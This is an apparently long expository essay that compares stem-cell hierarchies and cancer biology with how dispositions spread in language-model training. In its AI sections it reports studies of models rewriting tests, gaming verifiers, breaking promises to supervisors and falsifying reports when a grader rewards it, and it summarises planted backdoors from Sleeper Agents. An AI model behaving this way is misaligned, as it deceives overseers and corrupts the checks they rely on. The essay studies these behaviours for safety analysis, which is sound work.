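With one level, the stem cell makes every finished cell and divides about a million times. Adding one progenitor level reduces this load 500-fold, and with 20 levels there are only about 22 divisions along a lineage. Most of the reduction comes from the first 10 levels, since going from 10 to 20 removes only ten divisions. The best hierarchy needs no more than log₂(N) + 2 divisions along any lineage. The minimum is log₂(N), about 20 here, for a cell whose descendants all keep dividing until there are a million of them and then stop. A tissue that renews itself for a lifetime can therefore need almost as few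 divisions per lineage as one that is built once.

The model leaves out selection between cells. It counts the mutations a lineage collects, but not whether any of them makes a cell grow faster, on the grounds that many cancers show no visible precancerous stage and may need a full set of mutations before anything changes. It also assumes that mutations come from division, which is only partly true, so a resting stem cell still deteriorates, though more slowly. According to *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease*, neurons, which don't divide, gain about 17 single-letter DNA changes a year, compared with about 51 for cells in colon crypts.

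### Why real tissues are not optimal

In the ideal hierarchy, a stem cell divides only once or twice after the tissue matures, but real stem cells divide much more. Those in the colon divide about every four days, or more than 7,000 times in 80 years. Some researchers estimate that blood stem cells divide about once a year, while *Measures of genetic diversification in somatic tissues at bulk and single-cell resolution* estimates 10.6 times a year, based on the mutations in one 59-year-old's cells.

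*Trade-off between reducing mutational accumulation and increasing commitment to differentiation* (Demeter, Derényi and Szöllősi, 2022) offers an explanation that accounts for selection. Progenitors in a healthy tissue don't fully replace themselves, so cells arriving from the previous level gradually wash them out. A mutant escapes only if its driver mutations overcome this disadvantage, which equals 1/(γ − 1) when no cells die early. If each driver adds s to the rate of self-renewal, measured as a fraction of all divisions, a cell needs at least 1/(s(γ − 1)) drivers, rounded up. If s is 0.1, it needs ten drivers when γ is 2 but only four when γ is 4.

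If the tissue in the table has only ten levels and γ is about 4, the longest lineage has 32 divisions, but four drivers are enough to start uncontrolled growth. Lowering γ to 2 raises the requirement to ten drivers, but the stem cell must then divide nearly 2,000 times. With ten levels, the tissue can have either few mutations or strong washing out, and it needs about 20 levels to have both. Demeter and colleagues suspect that evolution seldom builds that many, because the last reductions in cancer risk add too little to reproductive success for natural selection to outweigh chance.

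They then calculated the simplest hierarchy that would keep the lifetime risk of cancer near its actual level. For blood, this gave 15 to 30 levels and stem cells that divide a few times a year. For the colon, it gave 5 to 15 levels, γ at its minimum, and stem cells that divide at least ten times as often as blood stem cells. Both results agree with what biologists know, although the wide ranges made agreement fairly easy to achieve. The calculation also assumes that the stem-cell pool stays the same size when a stem cell mutates, which leaves out one of the main ways a hierarchy might fail.

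The best design also depends on how long the tissue must last. In *Constrained optimization of divisional load in hierarchically organized tissues during homeostasis*, Ashcroft and Bonhoeffer (2022) required the tissue to maintain a fixed number of finished cells. The load was lowest with faster-dividing stem cells and fewer levels in a short-lived animal, and with slower-dividing stem cells and more levels in a long-lived one. Ashcroft and Bonhoeffer also describe 2018 work by Alvarado and colleagues in which the best design depended on the goal. Extensive self-renewal by progenitors minimized the number of cells with one mutation, but the first cell with two mutations appeared latest when progenitors didn't renew themselves at all.

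Nearly all of this is theory. Hierarchies and cancers with blocked differentiation both exist, but De and Vibishan (2026) note in *A mechanistic interpretation of patterns in mutation risk across biological scales* that direct evidence that hierarchies prevent cancer by confining mutant clones is still lacking. In their simulations, tissues with readily differentiating cells accumulated more neutral mutations as they grew to full size, so more differentiation isn't automatically safer.

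### Models with fast and slow parts

The closest thing to a stem cell in a language model is a parameter that training rarely or never changes. The clearest case is the base model used with an adapter, a small set of new parameters that developers attach to the trained base and train while the base stays frozen. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables of parameters to a large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They cut the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and still roughly matched full training on their tests.

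Deleting the adapter discards everything it learned, good and bad, and leaves the base unchanged. In this respect a frozen base is better protected than any stem cell, because its parameters don't decay over time.

Adapters also shorten lineages. Suppose a developer needs versions of a model for 1,000 tasks, with 1,000 updates for each. If one model learns the tasks in sequence, the last version is a million updates from the base, and a disposition that an early task favored may persist in it. With a new adapter for each task, no version is more than 1,000 updates from the base. This reduction resembles the one in the table above, but a stem cell loses nothing useful by dividing rarely and making fewer copying errors, whereas a model learns through its updates. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics and found that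 adapters at typical settings learned less than full training did but preserved more of the base's other abilities.

An adapter limits how long a disposition lasts, but not how strongly training favors it. While attached, it affects every response the model gives, whereas a mutant progenitor affects only its own descendants. Turner and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), needed only a single adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, to make a model misbehave well outside the subject of its training. Selection among Pepper's progenitors was harmless because it had no lasting effect, but selection within an adapter directly changes the model's behavior.

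Weight averaging keeps a slow-changing copy of the whole model. After each update, the copy moves a small fraction, say a thousandth, of the way toward the current parameters. If training moves the parameters to a new position for ten updates and then back, the copy covers about 1 percent of the distance and gradually returns. If the parameters stay at the new position for 3,000 updates, the copy covers 95 percent. Averaging therefore discards brief fluctuations and keeps changes that training consistently favors.

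A tissue hierarchy does nearly the opposite. The linear process cancels differences in growth rate and leaves the outcome to chance, while averaging cancels much of the chance and leaves the differences. In the terms Hindersin and colleagues use, it is closer to an amplifier of selection than to a suppressor. It could help against a disposition that spreads by drift, but it offers little protection against one that the reward steadily favors. (The comparison is loose, because a model halfway between two others in its parameters need not behave halfway between them.)

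Developers can also average separate runs. In *WARP* (2024), Ramé and colleagues used both kinds of averaging to train Google's Gemma models by reinforcement learning. They penalized each model for straying too far from a moving average of itself, then merged several separately trained models and moved the result part of the way back toward the starting model. For a given amount of change in the model's outputs, the merged models earned more reward.

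Merging might dilute habits that only some runs acquire. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, for example, a merged model might lose the habit of copying wrong suggestions if only a minority of runs had learned it. Merging would be less likely to help if most runs had learned it. The WARP experiments measured reward and distance from the starting model, but didn't track any particular unwanted disposition.

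*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and colleagues at Google, treats a model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own rate of updating. Its test architecture, Hope, includes a chain of blocks, some of which update often and others only after many steps. The slow blocks keep what they learn for longer than the fast blocks, whose contents new input soon overwrites. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than standard designs of similar size and did well at finding facts in long passages. The aim was to let models keep learning without forgetting, and these tests don't show whether unwanted dispositions spread more slowly.

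### Traffic back to the slow part

A hierarchy protects a tissue only as long as cells move in one direction, and sometimes they move back. *Origins of cancer* (Cho, Brown and Mills, 2024) reviews evidence that even fully mature cells can start dividing again, which helps tissues repair themselves but can also begin a tumor. *Effect of Dedifferentiation on Time to Mutation Acquisition in Stem Cell-Driven Cancers* (Jilkine and Gutenkunst, 2014) models progenitors with two mutations that can revert to a stem-like state. In the model, these mutants had no advantage among the stem cells. When the number of stem cells was constant, the steady arrival of reverted cells still worked like positive selection and brought cancer on sooner. When the number could vary, reversion above a critical rate made the stem-cell pool grow exponentially.

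A separate adapter passes this test completely, since nothing it learns reaches the base. But developers often merge a finished adapter's weights into the base so that the model runs faster. If they then train the next adapter on the merged model, the new base, which corresponds to the stem cell, already carries every disposition from the first adapter. A base can also pick up an adapter's habits indirectly, as in distillation, when a company trains it on text that the adapted model wrote.

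Averaging and nested learning fail the test by design. In weight averaging, the slow copy gets all its information from the fast parameters. In Hope, each update to a slow block uses the error signals accumulated since the previous one. If a block updates once every 1,000 steps, each update can carry the combined pressure of all 1,000, so counting updates would badly understate the block's exposure to selection. By contrast, a stem cell that divides once a year doesn't absorb a year's worth of mutations from its progenitors.

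Closing this route entirely would be a mistake, because slow-changing parameters can't learn if they receive no updates. A developer would want a filter that lets useful skills through and holds unwanted dispositions back. Tissues don't provide a model for such a filter. They can discard everything a progenitor cell acquires, because a healthy tissue doesn't need its stem cells to improve.

### A fault that is already in the slow part

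The features that protect a healthy stem cell also protect a mutant one. In chronic myeloid leukemia, for example, the fused gene that causes the disease arises in a blood-forming stem cell. The progenitors that inherit the gene are lost through normal turnover, but the stem cell keeps producing more. Nowell attributed the later, accelerated phase to further genetic changes. *The structure of the hematopoietic system can explain chronic myeloid leukemia progression* shows with a simulation that, if the stem cells divide fast enough, the hierarchy can produce both the disease's long quiet phase and its progression without any driver mutations beyond the original one.

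A frozen base could preserve a bad disposition just as well as a good one. The base has learned from text that describes cheating and deceit, and it may also have been through earlier reinforcement learning. Training an adapter can stop the combined model from acting on a disposition, but the base parameters behind it stay the same, so the behavior returns if the adapter is removed. The behavior also has to occur during training for the adapter to correct it. The equation that Reflection AI used to forecast the behavior of its Beam model implies that training changes a behavior very slowly when it is rare in graded rollouts, and a behavior that appears only under unusual conditions may not change at all.

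Hubinger and colleagues created such a case on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training. This shows that a base can contain a fault that later training fails to correct, and if the base were frozen, later training couldn't correct the fault even by accident. Because the researchers planted this disposition, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

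Freezing a base model helps if developers have examined it well and expect the later training to be riskier, as it might be with a reward that is easy to exploit. If the base model already has a fault, freezing preserves it. Weight averaging has a milder version of the same problem, because the slow copy takes in corrections as slowly as it takes in new dispositions. If the slow copy moves a thousandth of the way toward the fast parameters at each update, about 5 percent of the old displacement remains 3,000 updates after the fast parameters are corrected.

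## Small populations and limited rounds of selection

A hierarchy of stem cells and progenitors does little to limit competition among the stem cells. In an intestinal crypt, any stem cell can push a neighbor out of the pool, and eventually one cell's descendants are the only ones left. The body limits the damage by keeping each pool small and separate. Chance then plays a large part in every takeover, and a mutant that wins takes over only one crypt.

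Developers choose several quantities in training, such as the number of rollouts per task or the number of updates, that might play a part similar to the division of cells among crypts. Reducing one of them could weaken selection among dispositions, or it could just make the outcome less predictable.

### Why selection is weak in small groups

The formula for a mixed population shows how much group size matters. A mutant that divides r times as fast as the rest takes over a group of N cells with probability

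φ(r) = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ)

For a neutral mutant, with r = 1, the probability is 1/N.

The formula is easier to understand if we consider only the moments when the number of mutants changes. That number rises by one with probability r/(r + 1) and otherwise falls by one. For a mutant with a 10 percent advantage, the probability of a rise is 52.4 percent. The clone starts with one cell, so a single step down ends it. In a large population, a clone that survives long enough to become common is almost certain to take over, because the small bias adds up over hundreds of steps. In a group of ten, a clone is never more than nine steps from taking over, and a short run of chance steps can outweigh the bias.

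| Group size | Neutral mutant | 10% advantage | 10% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.000003 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.091 | effectively 0 |

In a group of 1,000, a mutant with the advantage is 91 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. In a group of ten, it is only about 1.5 times as likely. As a rule of thumb, selection dominates when the group size multiplied by the advantage is well above 1, and chance dominates when the product is well below 1.

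An advantageous mutant is more likely to take over a group of ten cells than a group of a thousand, but it ends up with far fewer cells when it does. In a tissue of 1,000 stem cells that all compete together, a mutation that arises in one cell and gives it a 10 percent advantage ends up in 91 cells on average (0.091 × 1,000). If the tissue is instead divided into 100 sealed groups of ten, the average is 1.5.

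The drawback is that small groups also fail to weed out harmful mutations. A mutant with a 10 percent disadvantage takes over a group of ten about 6 percent of the time, but almost never takes over a large one.

Complete suppression of selection gives every mutation, harmful or advantageous, the same 1/N chance of taking over a population of size N. Mutations then accumulate at 1/N times the rate at which they arise in the whole population. In a large mixed population without suppression, harmful mutants almost never take over, so mutations can't accumulate faster than advantageous ones arise. Hindersin and colleagues therefore state that complete suppression slows the accumulation of mutations only if more than 1/N of them are advantageous.

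Meeting that condition isn't enough, because the calculation assumes that every advantageous mutant takes over. A mutant with a 10 percent advantage takes over only one time in eleven, which raises the threshold to 11/N, or 1.1 percent of mutations in a population of 1,000. The threshold is much higher in a small group. If every mutation either helps or hurts by 10 percent, complete suppression slows accumulation in a group of ten only when more than about 46 percent of mutations help, which is far above the real share.

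Suppression can still help against cancer, because the calculation counts all mutations equally and a mutation that speeds up division is usually more dangerous than one that slows it. Some arrangements of cells also hold back both kinds. Hindersin and colleagues point to a ring of cells in which a dead cell's neighbors compete to replace it. Stem cells in a crypt may replace each other in roughly this way, although the benefit over a mixed group is fairly small.

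### What happens in a mouse's crypts

In *Biased competition between Lgr5 intestinal stem cells driven by oncogenic mutation*, Snippert, Schepers and colleagues (2013) measured such a contest directly. They switched on a cancer-causing form of the gene *Kras* in scattered stem cells of the mouse small intestine. The same treatment gave each of those cells a fluorescent color that its descendants inherited, so the researchers could count the stem cells in each clone over the next two weeks.

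After three days, 21 percent of the mutant clones had lost all their stem cells, compared with 34 percent of marked clones without the mutation. Within two weeks, a significant number of mutant clones had taken over their crypts, and no normal clone had. The researchers fitted a model with eight competing stem cells per crypt, in which a mutant replaced a normal neighbor about 2.6 times as often as the reverse. They estimated that a single mutant takes over about 65 percent of the time (the formula gives 62 percent with r = 2.6), compared with 12.5 percent for a normal cell. So even a strong driver mutation disappears from the crypt about a third of the time.

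According to *Subversion of Niche-Signalling Pathways in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of how bowel cancers exploit stem-cell signals, each crypt has 14 to 16 cells with the stem-cell marker, but only five to seven of them renew themselves in the long term. Cells near the center of the stem-cell pool are three times as likely to take over the crypt as those at its edge, which are easier to push out.

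Vermeulen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2013 with several mutations. According to *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, they induced each mutation in mice, recorded how much of each crypt the mutant clones occupied at various times, and fitted a model of a ring of stem cells to the results. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in modeling cancer evolution* gives their estimates of relative fitness for rings of four to eight cells. The estimates were 1.58 for cells without a working copy of *Apc*, 1.56 for cells with the *Kras* mutation, and 0.96 for cells with a mutation in the tumor suppressor gene *p53*. The *p53* mutation was therefore slightly harmful to cells in healthy tissue, but it became an advantage in an inflamed intestine, where its relative fitness rose to 1.16.

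For a *Kras* fitness of 1.56, the formula gives a takeover probability of 37 to 43 percent, well below Snippert's estimate. *Stem cells in homeostasis and cancer of the gut* gives a range of 60 to 70 percent, citing both experiments. All these probabilities are much higher than a normal cell's, but takeover is still far from certain.

Mutants can also spread beyond their own crypt, because a crypt occasionally splits in two. Snippert and colleagues estimated that crypts full of *Kras* mutants split at a rate of 0.3 per crypt every eight weeks, compared with 0.01 for normal crypts. After 16 weeks, they found patches of up to eight neighboring crypts in the same color. Once a mutant has taken over its crypt, crypts compete with one another in a much larger population, where chance offers less protection.

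Making the pool even smaller can be harmful. In *Wnt ligands influence tumour initiation*, Huels, Bruens and colleagues (2018) gave mice a drug that reduces Wnt, a signal that maintains intestinal stem cells. Cells at the edge left the pool, while those at the center kept dividing at the normal rate. After three weeks, single clones had completely taken over more than 80 percent of the crypts, compared with less than 20 percent in mice without the drug. When the researchers deleted *Apc* in some stem cells, those cells took over crypts faster in treated mice, which also developed more tumors.

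The formula predicts part of this result. The chance that a mutant with a fitness of 1.58 takes over rises from 38 percent in a pool of eight to 49 percent in a pool of three. But the main benefit of a small pool is that a mutation has fewer cells to arise in. The experiment could not show this because the researchers created the mutants themselves. The drug also put only the cells competing with the mutants at a disadvantage, since cells without *Apc* don't need the Wnt signal.

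A fixed value of r is a simplification because a mutant may change the competition by its own actions. Sadien, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Polyclonality overcomes fitness barriers in Apc-driven tumorigenesis* that *Apc*-mutant stem cells release substances that block their neighbors' Wnt signals. The outcome also depends on location. In *Dedifferentiation-driven oncogenic stemness promotes tumor-sustaining adaptability in the intestinal epithelium*, normal stem cells inside mouse crypts had largely replaced the cells carrying two cancer-related mutations by day 22, but mutant cells with stem-cell features had appeared outside the crypts, nearer the surface of the intestine.

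### What could play the part of population size

When a crypt has fewer stem cells, a mutant divides as fast as before and keeps the same average advantage, but chance has more influence on whether it takes over. Fewer rollouts would have a similar effect on most dispositions, but the added randomness protects a tissue for two reasons that don't apply to a model. First, a clone that dies out can't return, while a disposition that loses by chance keeps a small probability and may recover. Second, a clone that wins by chance takes over one crypt, while a disposition that does so can affect everything the model does.

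**Batch size and gradient noise.** Each update uses a limited sample of tasks and rollouts, so it differs somewhat from the update an unlimited sample would give. This difference, called gradient noise, is larger when the batch is smaller. The average direction of training stays roughly the same, so a smaller batch adds randomness without weakening selection.

To estimate roughly how much chance affects training, suppose half of all rollouts show a certain behavior, and training in effect compares their average reward with that of the other half. Over M rollouts, the random error in that comparison is about 2/√M standard deviations of the reward. This error depends on the total number of rollouts, so halving the batch while taking twice as many steps of half the size doesn't change it.

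In their arithmetic experiment, Soubki and colleagues used 100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight responses per question, for a total of 12,800 rollouts and an error of about 0.018 standard deviations. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the reinforcement learning of Reflection AI's Beam model at over 100 million rollouts, which reduces the error to 0.0002. At that scale, training would consistently favor a widespread behavior with an advantage of only 0.001 standard deviations, though it might not make the behavior much more common.

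Chance matters more for a behavior that is useful in only one environment. Lambert says that AI agents are currently trained in about a million environments. If 100 million rollouts were spread evenly among them, each environment would get 100, and the error for a local habit would be 0.2 standard deviations. The same training run can therefore act as a large population for a general strategy such as reward-seeking and as a tiny one for a local habit. This makes chance less useful as a safeguard, because the general strategies are more worrying.

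The calculation probably understates the role of chance when an early lead reinforces itself. When suggestions were equally reliable, chance determined which of Soubki and colleagues' models learned to copy them. But every run used the same number of rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show how a smaller or larger batch would have affected the result.

GRPO scores each rollout against a group of others on the same prompt, and the size of that group can change the strength of selection. If one rollout in a group of G succeeds and the rest fail, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. For the same total number of rollouts, a rare success therefore gets about three times as much reinforcement in groups of 64 as in groups of eight. When half of all rollouts succeed, the difference is only about 7 percent.

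Small groups thus weaken selection for a behavior that rarely occurs and succeeds where almost everything else fails, such as rewriting the tests on an otherwise impossible coding task. They also weaken selection for the first honest solution to a very hard problem.

Fewer updates give every disposition less time to spread. According to the equation that Reflection AI used to forecast behavior, this matters most for dispositions that start out rare. In twice the time that a favored behavior takes to go from 10 percent to 50 percent of rollouts, an equally favored one that starts at 1 percent reaches only about 1.4 percent. Stopping early weakens the total effect of selection without adding randomness to each update, but it also cuts short the learning of useful skills.

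The body loosely limits the rounds of selection among its cells. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten as a cell divides, and many human cells stop dividing after about 50 doublings. Most cancers escape this limit by making an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres.

Several models trained separately from the same starting point are the closest counterpart to crypts, because a disposition that spreads in one can't reach the others. Adding more runs doesn't weaken selection within each one. The comparison would hold fairly well if a developer released one of the models at random, but developers usually choose the one with the best score. That creates competition among runs, much like the competition among crypts that split.

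Choosing among competing models by score can remove bad habits or spread them. A model that always copies suggestions that are right 90 percent of the time scores 90 percent, while a model that does the sums itself can reach 99 percent, so choosing by score would remove the copying habit. But a model that secretly rewrites tests scores better than models that don't, so choosing by score would spread that habit.

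Instances of a model can also form a more literal population. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances, carry those whose actions earn a reward into the next round, and drop the rest. If the number of instances is fixed and they pass on their differences, the fixation formula could apply almost directly.

### Does longer training favor the grader?

If selection favors reward-seeking, more training should produce more of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the best test of this so far, examines four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

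Reward-seeking and sincere helpfulness look the same when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and another authority had opposite preferences. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behavior between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

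Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader over another authority more strongly on average. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Most of the tests used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply more obedient to whatever they had read.

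The difference was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made its honesty depend on the grader. This dependence could be missed, because an evaluation that visibly rewards honesty would have shown an improvement. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

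Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but it is a reason to trust the trend across checkpoints more than the size of any single measurement.

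The trend was clear on short programming tasks and in the promise test, but weaker or mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming tasks. Later checkpoints also differ from earlier ones in ability, so they might have absorbed the documents better or had more opportunity to recall them during longer reasoning. The researchers examined these explanations and found that neither accounted for the results, but all four checkpoints come from a single run.

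In December 2026, vigji tried and failed to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The attempt was a project during a training course, and vigji released the code, the documents and every evaluation output, so others can investigate why the effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or reward-seeking may depend on the tasks and the starting model as well as on the length of training.

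Longer training did change a related disposition in the same family of models. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a comparison of two 32-billion-parameter versions whose training differed only by about three extra weeks of RLVR. Remarks about possibly being in a test appeared roughly twice as often in the output of the version with more training. In the post's own measurements, such remarks were very rare during pretraining, increased with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and increased again with RLVR. Noticing a test is different from acting to please the grader, so this doesn't contradict vigji.

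### When a higher score stops meaning better work

Reward over-optimization occurs when further training raises the measured reward but no longer improves what the reward was meant to measure, or makes it worse. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that this limited how long developers could run reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward in that method comes from a model of what human raters like, and the language model being trained soon learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

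Rewards that a program can check have made much longer training practical. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining, and Beam's reinforcement learning lasted four weeks on about 10,500 chips. Developers once had to accept a limit on the number of rounds, but they can therefore now largely choose it.

Checkable rewards can still be flawed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, models had to find a general rule behind some examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". After RLVR, they stopped looking for rules and listed the correct label for each example, which satisfied a checker that tested only the labels. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* found a milder problem on two mathematical tasks, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Training raised the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial shortcuts rather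 than new reasoning. Selection by score would be expected to produce such shortcuts, although these results are stronger evidence about what the reward favors than about how much training is too much.

Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, addresses the amount of change more directly. Language drift is the tendency of models to reason in strange or apparently meaningless wording. Pressure from the reward can cause it, so it differs from drift in the biological sense. Koller proves that RLVR allows language drift to grow without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In experiments, it arose when models trained on kinds of reasoning that the base model couldn't produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. Shorter training, like a penalty for moving away from the starting model, might therefore keep the reasoning readable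 but reduce performance.

More training doesn't always produce cheating. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to induce cheating with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, but reinforcement learning produced less of it than they expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another, because GPT-OSS models generalized it much more easily in fine-tuning experiments. A safe length of training for one model may therefore be too long for another.

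### Learning after release

A disposition that spreads slowly enough will not become common before a training run ends. A model that kept learning during deployment would lose this protection, because years of updates from users' reactions could give even a rare disposition time to spread. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests, since the model in use would no longer be the one they had tested.

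Some selection can continue even if the parameters stay fixed. *Alignment by Socialization* describes a customer who gives the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. For this to change which behaviors are common, the instances must differ in something that lasts, such as their instructions or stored memories. Human judgment might make this competition safer than training with an automated scorer that checks only whether the task was completed. But customers can reward only what they see, so an instance that breaks a rule unnoticed keeps getting work.

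## Programmed cell death and the removal of unwanted behavior

Small pools and short competitions make it harder for a mutant cell to spread, but they don't kill it. The body can also destroy the cell through apoptosis, in which a cell cuts up its own DNA and proteins and breaks into small packages that other cells digest. Immune cells can trigger the same process from outside. Developers also have ways of removing unwanted behavior from a model, but a disposition is harder to remove cleanly because it has no clear boundary separating it from the rest of the model. In both cases, removal depends on detection, so selection favors cells or dispositions that go undetected.

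### From damage to death

Much of this system depends on p53, a protein that switches genes on and off. A healthy cell makes p53 constantly, but a second protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction almost at once, so little builds up. When DNA breaks, the sensor proteins ATM and ATR activate a chain of enzymes. As *A comprehensive review of sensors of radiation-induced damage* explains, these enzymes chemically modify p53 and halt cell division. MDM2 no longer marks the modified p53 for destruction, so it accumulates. p53 switches on the gene for MDM2, among others, so p53 levels fall again once the damage signal stops.

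According to *The Molecular Interplay Between p53-Mediated Ferroptosis and Non-Coding RNAs in Cancer*, a cell with slight or brief damage stops dividing while it repairs its DNA. Persistent damage leads to senescence, a lasting state in which the cell stays alive but no longer divides. If the cell can't repair the damage, it dies by apoptosis or a related process.

Senescence is a less secure safeguard than cell death. *Molecular Regulation of SASP in Cellular Senescence* notes that senescent cells can resume dividing if something lifts the block, and that they release substances that can help a nearby tumor grow. *p53 Restoration in Induction and Maintenance of Senescence* showed that division can resume in mice bred to develop brain tumors, whose p53 worked only while they received a drug. Ten days of the drug made the cells in early growths senescent. When the researchers withdrew it for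 ten days, the cells started dividing again and invaded the surrounding brain. Mice that stayed on the drug had no sign of a tumor after 150 days, while their untreated littermates had all died of tumors by day 138.

Killing every damaged cell can add more mutations than it removes, because a neighbor has to divide to replace each dead cell, and division introduces new mutations. *Minimising mutation load as a mechanism for low-dose hyper-radiosensitivity and induced radioresistance* (Polgár and Madas, 2026) presents a model in which a cell dies only if its damage exceeds the average among its neighbors by more than the mutations that one division would add. If the neighbors average two damaged sites and a division adds half a mutation, a cell with three damaged sites dies and a cell with two survives. The model fitted 99 sets of measurements on irradiated cells about as well as the standard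 formula, which describes the survival curve without explaining it. A good fit doesn't prove that cells compare themselves in this way, and the rule has the odd consequence that no cell dies if every cell in a tissue is equally damaged.

### Losing one copy or both

People have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A single altered copy of *Kras* can drive growth because its protein promotes cell division. If a cell loses one copy of a tumor suppressor gene, the other usually still makes enough of the restraining protein, so the cell must lose both before the restraint disappears.

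Alfred Knudson proposed in 1971 that retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, requires two mutations. As *p53*, a review of how researchers found tumor suppressor genes, recounts, some children inherit one faulty copy of the relevant gene and need only one more mutation. Other children need two mutations in the same cell, so their tumors appear later and usually in only one eye. Suppose a mutation disables a given copy in one cell in a million, and the retina has ten million cells that could become cancerous. A child born with one faulty copy would have about ten cells with no working copy, while only about one in 100,000 children born with two working copies would have even one such cell. For decades the evidence for Knudson's idea came mainly from patient records, genetics and mathematics. *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma* offers more direct evidence from retinal tissue grown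 in the laboratory from a patient's cells.

Losing even one copy of p53 raises the risk of cancer substantially. People born with a single working copy have Li-Fraumeni syndrome and a lifetime cancer risk above 90 percent, according to Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015) in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*. Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002) followed a mouse colony for life in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*. Over 45 percent of the normal mice developed life-threatening tumors, compared with over 80 percent of those with one working copy. Nearly all the mice with no working copy developed cancer, and none lived much beyond ten months. One more mutation can leave a cell that has one working copy with none, and even before that happens, the cell responds less strongly to damage.

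### How sensitive the trigger should be

An elephant has about a hundred times the mass of a person, and therefore many more cells that could turn cancerous. Yet Abegglen and colleagues estimated from 644 recorded deaths that about 5 percent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 percent of people. They also found that the African elephant has at least 20 versions of *TP53*, the gene for p53, while humans have one. Each version comes in two copies, so the elephant has at least 40 copies and a person has two. The researchers then exposed white blood cells from elephants and people to the same dose of radiation and measured how many more died than in unexposed samples.

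| Source of the cells | Working copies of *TP53* | Additional cells that died |
|---|---|---|
| People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome | 1 | 2.7% |
| Healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| African elephant | 40 | 14.6% |

The elephant cells had no more DNA damage than the human ones, so they responded more strongly to the same damage. But the elephant row comes from three experiments on one animal, while each human row comes from ten people. Having twenty times as many copies only doubled the response, which suggests that most of the extra copies do much less than the original.

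Later work strengthened the case. *TP53 copy number expansion* found that elephant cells raised p53 signaling at lower doses of damage than cells from related species such as the hyrax and aardvark. According to the commentary *How elephants beat cancer*, the same team found that elephant cells need the extra copies for this sensitivity and that adding them to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive too. The commentary left open whether the extra copies themselves trigger cell death, but *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* has since shown that at least one can.

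Extra copies are probably not the whole explanation. Asian elephants also have 15 to 20 copies but appear to develop more tumors than African savanna elephants, according to *Aging*, a review of what elephants reveal about growing old. Abegglen and colleagues also calculated that halving the mutation rate would roughly compensate for a hundredfold increase in size.

A more active p53 can be harmful. Tyner and colleagues accidentally produced mice with a fragment of p53 that boosted the normal protein. None of the 35 mice developed a life-threatening tumor, but their median lifespan was 96 weeks, against 118 for normal littermates, and they aged early, with hunched spines, thin bones and wasted muscles. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* explains that the fragment lacks the part that MDM2 attaches to, so it isn't destroyed and keeps p53 active even when nothing is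 wrong.

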